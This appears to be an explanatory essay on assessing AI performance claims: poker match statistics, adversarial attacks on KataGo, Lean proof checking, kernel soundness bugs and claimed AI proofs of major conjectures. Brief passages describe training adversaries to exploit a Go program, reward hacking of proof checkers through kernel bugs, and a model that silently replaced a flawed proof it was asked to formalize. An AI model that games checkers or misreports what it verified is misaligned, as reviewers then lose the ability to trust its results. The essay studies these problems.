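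In poker, testing a bet by playing from a single position can mislead, because the bet's value depends on how often the player makes it and with which other hands. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets. A fairer test is to build a copy of the program that never donk bets, let it adjust the rest of its strategy, and play both versions against the same opponents. This captures the effects on other hands, but the difference in results is diluted because most hands never reach a point where the two versions differ.

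Duplicate deals reduce the number of hands needed to test a rarely used strategy. Both versions of the AI receive the same cards in the same seats, and testers measure the difference in their winnings. If the opponents also make the same choices, every hand in which the two versions act alike gives a difference of zero and adds no noise. The number of hands needed then grows with 1/f instead of 1/f², where f is the fraction of hands in which the strategy arises. A strategy that arises once in 20 hands therefore takes 20 times as many hands to test as one that arises in every hand, instead of 400 times as many.

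*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes a related method, which Brown and Sandholm used when one human played against five copies of Pluribus. They replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its winnings from the human's. A hand counted as zero if the human and the copy both folded in the first round after identical play.

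### Taking the luck out of poker

Luck can make even a long poker match inconclusive. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands over seven days against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand. Professionals consider this a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2016) that it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Their action-informed value assessment tool estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it.

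AIVAT requires a value function, which estimates how many chips each situation is worth to the program, and the program's strategy, including how often it bets, calls or folds with each hand. The calculation goes through the hand one random event at a time. In an invented example, the next card helps the program one time in four. The value function estimates the program's position at +4 chips if the card helps and −1 if it doesn't, so the average before the card is +0.25. If the helpful card comes, the program has gained 3.75 chips by luck, and AIVAT subtracts them. If it doesn't come, AIVAT adds 1.25.

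The program's own choices are also partly random, because a poker player who never varies is easy to predict. Suppose the program bets half the time, which the value function rates at +6, and checks (passes without betting) half the time, which it rates at +2. The average is +4, so when the program bets, AIVAT subtracts another 2 chips. If the program then wins 5 chips, its adjusted result is 5 − 3.75 − 2, a loss of 0.75, because it won less than expected given its luck.

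The opponent can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever cards it held, as long as its visible actions were the same. In the last step, AIVAT therefore averages over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each one that way. AIVAT can't correct for the opponent's random choices, because nobody knows how often a human would have done something else.

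The corrections don't favour the program, even if the value function is poor. In the example, the correction for the card is −3.75 a quarter of the time and +1.25 otherwise, which averages to zero. The average is zero for any estimates fixed in advance. Better estimates make the corrections follow the real luck more closely, so they remove more of the noise. In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of a program, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68 percent, even with a crude value function. With that reduction, about a tenth as many hands give the same certainty.

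But the value function has to be fixed before anyone sees the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) adjusted a value function on the 10,000 hands that Pluribus had played against groups of five professionals until it gave the conclusion they wanted. They could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance either that each of the 14 players had won or that each had lost. They know of no published match in which anyone did this, and they say that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. Still, readers of any luck-adjusted result should check when the researchers chose their value function.

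### The matches against professionals

Three programs played large matches against poker professionals between 2016 and 2019. DeepStack and Libratus played the two-player game, and Pluribus played the six-player game. The table gives the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors in brackets. Professionals regard 50 as a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand in the two-player game loses 750.

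| Match | Professionals | Hands | Win rate from chips | Win rate after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 | 44,852 | 492 (under 123) | 486 (under 25) |
| Libratus | 4 | 120,000 | 147 (about 40) | Not reported |
| Pluribus, one copy with five humans | 13, in rotation | 10,000 | −70 (88) | 48 (25) |
| Pluribus, five copies with one human | 2, separately | 10,000 | Not reported | 33 (15) |

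For DeepStack, AIVAT hardly changed the win rate but made it much more precise. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that the chip result was more than 4 standard errors above zero and the adjusted result more than 20, and the limits in the table come from these figures. The extra precision also let them judge individual players. They had asked each of the 33 professionals to play 3,000 hands, and 11 finished. DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a significant margin. The weak point is the opposition, because the players had described themselves as professionals when they signed up and only the top three finishers received prizes. They lost 492 on average, while folding every hand loses 750, which suggests that many of them played poorly or without much care.

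Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player poker, over 20 days and with a $200,000 prize pool. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of $100, that is 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which matches the reported win rate, so the reported rate comes from the plain chip count. Communications of the ACM gives the statistical significance as 99.98 percent, which implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths. The result needed no adjustment for luck because the lead was large and the match was long.

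AIVAT made the biggest difference for Pluribus, which lost chips to the five humans but came out ahead after the adjustment. The two figures are compatible because the chip result has a standard error of 88, which puts a true win rate of +48 well within its range. The professionals would have had to play about 124,000 hands instead of 10,000 for the chip result alone to be as precise as the adjusted figure.

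Still, the evidence from this match is weaker than the word "superhuman" suggests. Brown and Sandholm got a p-value of 0.028 using a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the program's favour. A two-tailed test, like the one used for DeepStack, would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence from the second Pluribus match is stronger, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.014, although only one of the two humans lost by a significant margin individually. Outsiders also can't easily check the adjusted result from the published hands. When Kim and Sandholm analysed those hands without Pluribus's action probabilities, they could correct only for luck in the cards, and their estimates ranged from −98 to −22 with standard errors of 75 or more.

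### The amateurish program that beat KataGo

The results so far don't show how a program would do against an opponent who had studied its weaknesses. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

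The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9 percent of its games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new adversary. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late.

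This second adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 96 percent, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Examining more positions lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million per move.

The adversary is bad at Go, and even amateurs beat it. Its score of 1,007 out of 1,052 was not luck, but it would be wrong to conclude from that score that the adversary was a superhuman player. An expert who watched its games and judged its play to be poor would be right. Human experts learned the adversary's trick from its games and used it, without help from a computer, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

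Elo ratings give each player one number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, they predict that A will usually beat C. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all four results.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. After further training against a KataGo network from December 2023, the adversary won 65 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to the training. Another adversary then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The later attacks win less often than the original did, so the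 extra training seems to have made KataGo harder to attack. But after two rounds of added training, KataGo still had the weakness, in positions that a human can easily handle correctly.

KataGo's match record is a good reason to trust the Go program over a professional in most positions. But if the professional warns that a ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured, the record is no reason to dismiss the warning, because KataGo earned almost none of it in positions of that kind.

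### The worst opponent

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as *exploitability*, how much a strategy loses against its strongest possible opponent compared with what a Nash equilibrium strategy would lose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Somebody who always plays rock will break even on average against a crowd of random players, just as an equilibrium player would. But an opponent who notices will play paper and win every time.

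A match estimates a program's average result against the people who played it, while exploitability depends on how much the program could lose to the opponent best able to beat it. More games against the same people make the average more precise, but they don't establish an upper limit on what a different opponent could win. The gap can be large. Moravčík and colleagues report that four poker programs from an annual computer competition, including top programs from 2016, could be beaten by over 3 big blinds per hand, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

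In games as large as Go or no-limit poker, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers can only look for an opponent that beats the program, and the amount it wins is a minimum for the program's exploitability. The method that had beaten the competition programs lost to DeepStack by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is encouraging, but the method chooses its actions as if there would be no more bets in the hand, so a better method might still succeed.

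The human matches are weaker tests of this kind. The professionals who played Libratus looked for weaknesses, but Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus had a module that used its opponents' moves to find and fill gaps in its strategy during the match. The match therefore shows how Libratus did with continuous repairs, and an unchanging copy might have done worse. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, and Brown and Sandholm take its steady results over 12 days as a sign that the humans found nothing to exploit. But 12 days may be too short, since they also note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, and that people learned to beat them with more experience.

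A trained attacker is a much harder test than a few days of human play, and training one can take relatively little computing power. Wang and colleagues used less than 14 percent as much as it took to train KataGo.

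## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof in one run, whereas comparing two Go programs can take thousands of games. An accepted proof can still mislead people if the formal statement isn't the theorem they had in mind or the checking software has a bug.

### From a statement to a checked proof

A mathematician or an AI system that uses Lean writes a theorem in a formal language and then supplies a proof. A small example, adapted from one by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, takes two lines without its proof:

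```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, n = 2 * j + 1
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n)
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` for a statement that can be true or false, and `∃` for "there exists". A number n is odd if n = 2j + 1 for some natural number j. The theorem is that if n is odd, then n times n is odd.

The proof is school algebra. If n = 2j + 1, then n² = 4j² + 4j + 1 = 2(2j² + 2j) + 1, so 2j² + 2j is the number the definition requires.

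People usually write proofs in Lean using commands called tactics, rather than writing out every logical step. Each tactic simplifies or splits up what remains to be proved. Lean uses the tactics to build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument in a very basic logical language. The *kernel*, a small part of the software, then checks the proof term step by step. As de Moura points out, users have to trust the kernel but not the tactics. If a tactic or an AI model produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

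Every proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice, and an author can add others. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean then gives a warning and treats the step as proved. This is useful in an unfinished proof, but a finished one must not depend on it. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list shows any use of `sorry`.

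### Four questions about an accepted proof

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a blog post called "...and the proof is checked in Lean". It gave four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes:

- Does the formal statement match the informal theorem? If the definition of `IsOdd` above lost its "+ 1", the kernel would still accept a proof, but the theorem would be about even numbers.
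- Does the code compile? If it doesn't, there is no complete proof to check.
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated? An author might have added the conclusion as an axiom, or changed a definition elsewhere so that a familiar-looking statement becomes trivial.
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions. But someone who knows the mathematics has to check whether the statement matches the theorem, which is called *statement fidelity*. Mistakes are easy to make because Lean's conventions sometimes differ from a textbook's. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper can mean something else in Lean.

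An author can also put the hard part of a proof into the statement as an assumption. "If these estimates hold, then the Riemann Hypothesis holds" might have a valid proof with no extra axioms and no `sorry`, but the estimates would still have to be proved, so a clean build isn't enough. In September 2025, Washburn asked other Lean users to review a repository in which, by his account, a theorem named "RH" compiled with no new axioms and no `sorry` (*Request build/review*, 2025), but the Riemann Hypothesis remained an open problem.

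### Bugs in the kernel

A proof system is sound if it cannot prove anything false. A single soundness bug can be disastrous because everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of "False" can use it to prove any theorem.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week of July 2026. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the earlier one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have cheated in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator, a tool Lean had launched that June for checking proofs from people or AI systems that might be dishonest. Comparator exports the proof from a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) and rechecks it separately.

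The other bug did affect Comparator. Ramana Kumar discovered it and used it in a repository, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, but nobody had proved it. Kumar's "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" three days later, and that they released a fix within an hour of his report.

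A common safeguard is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, often in different programming languages. Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This partly worked for the Collatz proof, since nanoda, a checker written in Rust, didn't have the same bug. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean therefore advised users who might face malicious proofs to update both programs.

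Two checkers may fail independently on ordinary proofs, but this is much less reassuring when someone is searching for an invalid proof that both will accept. Training an AI model on accepted proofs is itself a search of this kind, so it could lead to reward hacking. Developers can also use AI to find bugs in the checkers first. In September 2026 Lean announced fixes for three more soundness issues found by AI-driven attacks on its kernel.

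### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function takes a complex number and gives a complex number. It is zero at every negative even number, and these are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If this is true, the primes stay as close to their expected distribution as possible.

Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note but no conventional paper. The Lean code came in 14 parts and had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

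According to the note, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge started from Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials that vanish to a high order at many points to prove a similar result for curves over finite fields. It wasn't clear what could play the same role for the whole numbers. Alpöge credited Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with the decisive idea of using a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one group of symmetries to another. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

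Many news reports repeated his statement that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later said the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also conceded that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Messy code makes a proof harder to learn from, but it doesn't make the kernel more likely to accept a false step.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib is the library of formal definitions and theorems that most Lean users share. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which uses Buzzard's four questions as its criteria. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code himself and kept a public log of the checks. The table combines the joint statement with the log as Maier and Head Topics describe it.

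| Check | Result | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors, and dozens of people obtained the same export file | Missing files, or a build that works only on the author's computer |
| Compare the Mathlib files used with the official ones | Identical, byte for byte | Altered definitions in the library |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the result, or leaving a gap with `sorry` |
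| Rebuild in a sandbox | Same export file | Interference from the network or the rest of the computer |
| Replay every module in Lean's own kernel | Accepted | Code that gets past Lean without a valid proof |
| Run nanoda and lean4lean | Both accepted | A bug found only in Lean's own kernel |
| Run con-leche and con-ron | Both accepted | A flaw in Lean's logic, or a bug in the other checkers |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two tools | Exact match | Proof of a different theorem under the same name |

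Two of the checkers, Nanoda and con-leche, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and just over 3 minutes, respectively. Five modules initially exceeded lean4lean's limit on computing steps but passed under a higher limit.

Lean is a full programming language, and code in a project can run while Lean builds it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in a project could spoil its verification. The independent checkers read an exported file of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, which contains only definitions and proof steps and no program to run. Malicious code in Alpöge's files therefore could not have interfered with the checkers.

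Con-leche and con-ron go further than the other checkers because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs rely on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory were inconsistent, they would establish nothing, and neither would most other proofs in mathematics.

### Does the statement mean the Riemann Hypothesis?

None of these programs can check whether Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is right. Mathlib defines it as the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

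Readers have good reason to trust this definition. It is short enough for a person to read, and specialists in Lean and number theory have examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody wrote the definition to suit that proof. To keep the rest of the code from affecting the statement's meaning, the community put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, then compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in that file.

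A further test used Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n) for every whole number n above 5,040, where γ is about 0.577. The inequality involves no complex numbers or zeta function, so it is much harder to state wrongly. Volunteers derived it by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization, and the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. If Mathlib's statement had accidentally been much weaker than the real hypothesis, it should not have implied the inequality.

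Four of the five main theorems concern the hypothesis generalized to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about much wider families of functions, which this proof doesn't cover.

### What was still running

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November. But Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November the official kernel had not finished checking the full export, and the kernel stages of Comparator's run on the main proof were also unfinished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also lists the official kernel's run on the full export as unfinished that day. The joint statement may refer to the replay of the individual modules, which the official kernel had already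 completed.

The discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the proof, because the other checkers had accepted the full export and none had rejected it. But at least one check was described more favorably in the certification than in the log. Buzzard had said that he was waiting for Comparator.

*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* reports that experts still considered the proof sound in early December. Singal's article is mainly about a sceptic who announced a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the release and continued to deny that the code proved the hypothesis after the certification. A sceptic who finds the argument bizarre or impossible to follow now still needs to show either that Mathlib's statement differs from the Riemann Hypothesis or that several separate checkers all failed on the same proof.

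People claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of these claims is right. If the checks pass a wrong proof one time in a million and always pass a right one, a claim that passes is about 99.9 percent likely to be right. If they pass a wrong proof one time in 1,000, the figure is about 50 percent. Nobody has measured how often the checks pass a wrong proof, but their wide range is a reason to think it is very rare. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules also require publication and a waiting period.

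### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. A famous open problem was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", roughly meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can blow up, with a proof that its AI system had found in less than a week, according to Metz, in *Cyber Defence*. Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI published a written paper as well as Lean code.

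*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean had not checked the written proof. When an AI system turns a written proof into Lean, it usually starts with a formal statement of the theorem and keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it. The accepted proof does not have to follow the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI system has to depart from it to succeed.

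They demonstrate this with the cubic polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a written proof that relied on this factorization:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This is wrong. At x = 0, for instance, p(x) is 1 but the right-hand side is −1. The written proof also claims that both factors are nonnegative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is

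p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Here the square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least zero when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues had asked the model to write their argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization and returned a proof that compiled. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might conclude that their written argument was right.

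### Four derivatives or five

In OpenAI's paper, Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a lemma about undoing a derivative. The lemma concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. F averages zero over the torus. Let N be the operation of taking the derivative in one fixed direction. Then N⁻¹F is the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in that direction is F. The size ‖G‖ᵣ of a function G is the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. For each m, the two versions of the lemma are:

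- Written paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. In both versions, N⁻¹F can't be too large if F and its derivatives aren't. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a limit on one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has height at most about |k|^−(m+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply this height by about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result can multiply it by another |k|^m, which leaves at most about |k|^−3. On a two-dimensional torus, the number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so they contribute about r × r^−3 = r^−2 in total. The sum of r^−2 over all r is finite, so m + 4 derivatives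 are enough.

The Lean proof allows m + 1 derivatives for the two multiplications and then applies a general result that uses four more to get |k|^−4. This also gives a finite sum, but it takes (m + 1) + 4 = m + 5 derivatives. The extra derivative presumably caused no problems later, since F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

Nothing here suggests that the paper's inequality is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. But anyone using the stronger inequality in another paper couldn't cite the Lean code as proof.

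The written and Lean proofs also differ in how they bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, and in the bound they obtain. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature. The Lean proof doesn't use that theorem, and its bound also depends on how quickly the velocity varies from place to place. The Lean proof would therefore have compiled even if the paper had misapplied the theorem.

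### How much support the written proof gets

Lean strongly supports OpenAI's main theorem, provided that the formal statement accurately expresses it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object to the written argument.

They warn that a successful Lean check "may offer no confidence" in a written argument. This is right for the cubic, where the model could easily find a proof without help. For a long and difficult proof, an AI system may depend heavily on the written version, and a wrong central idea would probably make the Lean proof harder to complete. The Lean check is then some evidence for the overall strategy, but much weaker evidence for any particular lemma.

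Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, suggests another reason not to treat the Lean code as a review of the paper. Researchers on the Navier–Stokes problem were using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they had written it up in a way others could follow, and any valid proof of the theorem is enough for that.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. One can still get the right answer "in the limit" by running the program and answering "no" until it stops, though one may never know whether the latest answer is final. Harder problems need several limits, one inside another. Bastounis and colleagues claim that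 resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve.

The difficulty arises because whether a phrase has a clear meaning can depend on a very hard mathematical question. For example, "the smallest counterexample" refers to something only if a counterexample exists. But the claim is about a method that works for every possible text. A careful reader can still find that m + 4 has become m + 5, and GPT-6 Astra also found that mismatch in under four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for discrepancies. The result is a reason not to expect a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

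Alpöge's release avoids the problem because, as Torres points out, it has no written proof to mistranslate. People have only the formal statement to compare with ordinary mathematics.

### When the theorem is weaker than the claim

Even a faithful formal statement can be weaker than the result its authors announce. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe the forces between subatomic particles, and making these theories mathematically rigorous is part of another Clay prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code with their assessment.

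Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem does not count this form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, which Woit says OpenAI has not done. If he is right, the error is in the announcement, which a kernel cannot check. Only someone who knows the prize problem can compare the announcement with what the code proves.

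Software verification has the same weakness. One file-compression program came with a Lean proof that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. According to kirancodes.me, a Claude agent tested the program more than 105 million times and found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the theorem. One allowed an attacker to make the program unusable, which no theorem had ruled out. The theorem covers only files that the program itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to decompressing a file designed to cause trouble. The other bug was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was working correctly.

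## What referees add, and how a theorem comes to be accepted

Most published theorems have never been checked with a proof assistant. Mathematicians have relied instead on the expert judgment of *referees*, specialists who read a paper for a journal before the editor decides whether to publish it.

Journals require a paper's mathematics to be both correct and interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean doesn't help judge whether a result is interesting. For example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but no journal would publish that result. Referees also have to judge whether a result is new, which Lean's kernel can't do either.

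Referees are supposed to go through the whole argument to judge whether it is correct. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* notes that this can take years if a proof is long or uses new methods. In practice, many referees first ask whether the strategy could work at all, then check the steps where a mistake seems most likely. For example, the Davenport–Heilbronn function has a symmetry very like the zeta function's, but it has zeros off the line where the Riemann Hypothesis places the zeta function's nontrivial zeros. A proof of the hypothesis that relies only on that symmetry would also work for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, where the conclusion is false. A referee who notices this can reject the proof without finding the faulty step.

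It is hard to say how often referees pass a wrong proof, because measuring this would require rechecking a random sample of published papers in full. That was not feasible until AI systems could write Lean code. Spektrum reports only that people keep finding mistakes in published papers. Many are slips that the author can repair, such as a missing case, and the theorem still holds.

Occasionally the theorem itself is false. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a result about higher-dimensional algebraic structures, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it was false. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) in 2002, did not accept this until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of proof assistants, partly because of errors like this one.

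Such errors matter beyond the paper they appear in, because mathematicians can't check every result they use. They tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. But publication doesn't always bring acceptance. In 2021 a journal in Kyoto published Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, although Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had objected to a crucial step three years earlier. *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a later blog post, still calls the proof problematic.

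### Two proofs that were too hard to referee

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 percent. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees to examine it. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

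Mathematicians build on one another's theorems, so even a 1 percent chance of error in each one matters. If an argument depends on 100 results, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 percent.

Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to have computers check the whole proof, including the calculations. He and a large team finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. They confirmed the theorem and corrected errors in the published text. The referees had been right about the result, but some doubt had remained for 16 years after Hales announced the proof.

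Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a machine check of one of his own proofs before any referee had tried to check it. He and Dustin Clausen had developed a theory of "liquid vector spaces", which is meant to let mathematicians apply methods from algebra to problems about real numbers and continuous functions. The whole theory depended on one theorem, and in a December 2020 post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Scholze said that he had spent much of 2019 obsessed with its proof. Reading groups around the world were studying the theory, but as far as he knew, they had all stopped short of that proof. He considered the theorem so important that being 99.9 percent sure was not enough.

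Volunteers led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within about six months they had used Lean to check the part that worried Scholze, and they finished checking the full theorem in July 2022. The proof was correct apart from minor imprecisions.

Scholze also learned why his proof worked. He had not understood why it had to replace the real numbers with a more complicated object built from whole numbers. To formalize the proof, the volunteers had to work out a lot of geometry about convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. This made Scholze realize that the key step turned a problem about non-convex sets over the real numbers into one about convex sets over the whole numbers. Commelin found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's most advanced tools.

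So checking a proof formally can also explain it. But in this case, people wrote the Lean code and had to ask Scholze what he meant whenever they got stuck. When an AI system writes the code, the check is at least as strict, but nobody has to work through the proof this way.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

While others were still checking the code, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The Kepler panel had needed four years of reading to become about as confident. If refereeing served only to establish truth, Lean would have made most of it unnecessary.

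Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a proof can be correct without making that clear. OpenAI's 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations is an example. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. But he said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. It doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect to other areas. Maynard also found it very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof.

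Three days after OpenAI announced that proof, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Terence Tao, published a statement called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving famous open problems has marked progress because it usually meant finding a new idea or method. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) explains that other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the solution until it can go into a textbook, which may take decades. The medallists fear that AI companies are rushing out answers without leaving time for this work or for crediting earlier research.

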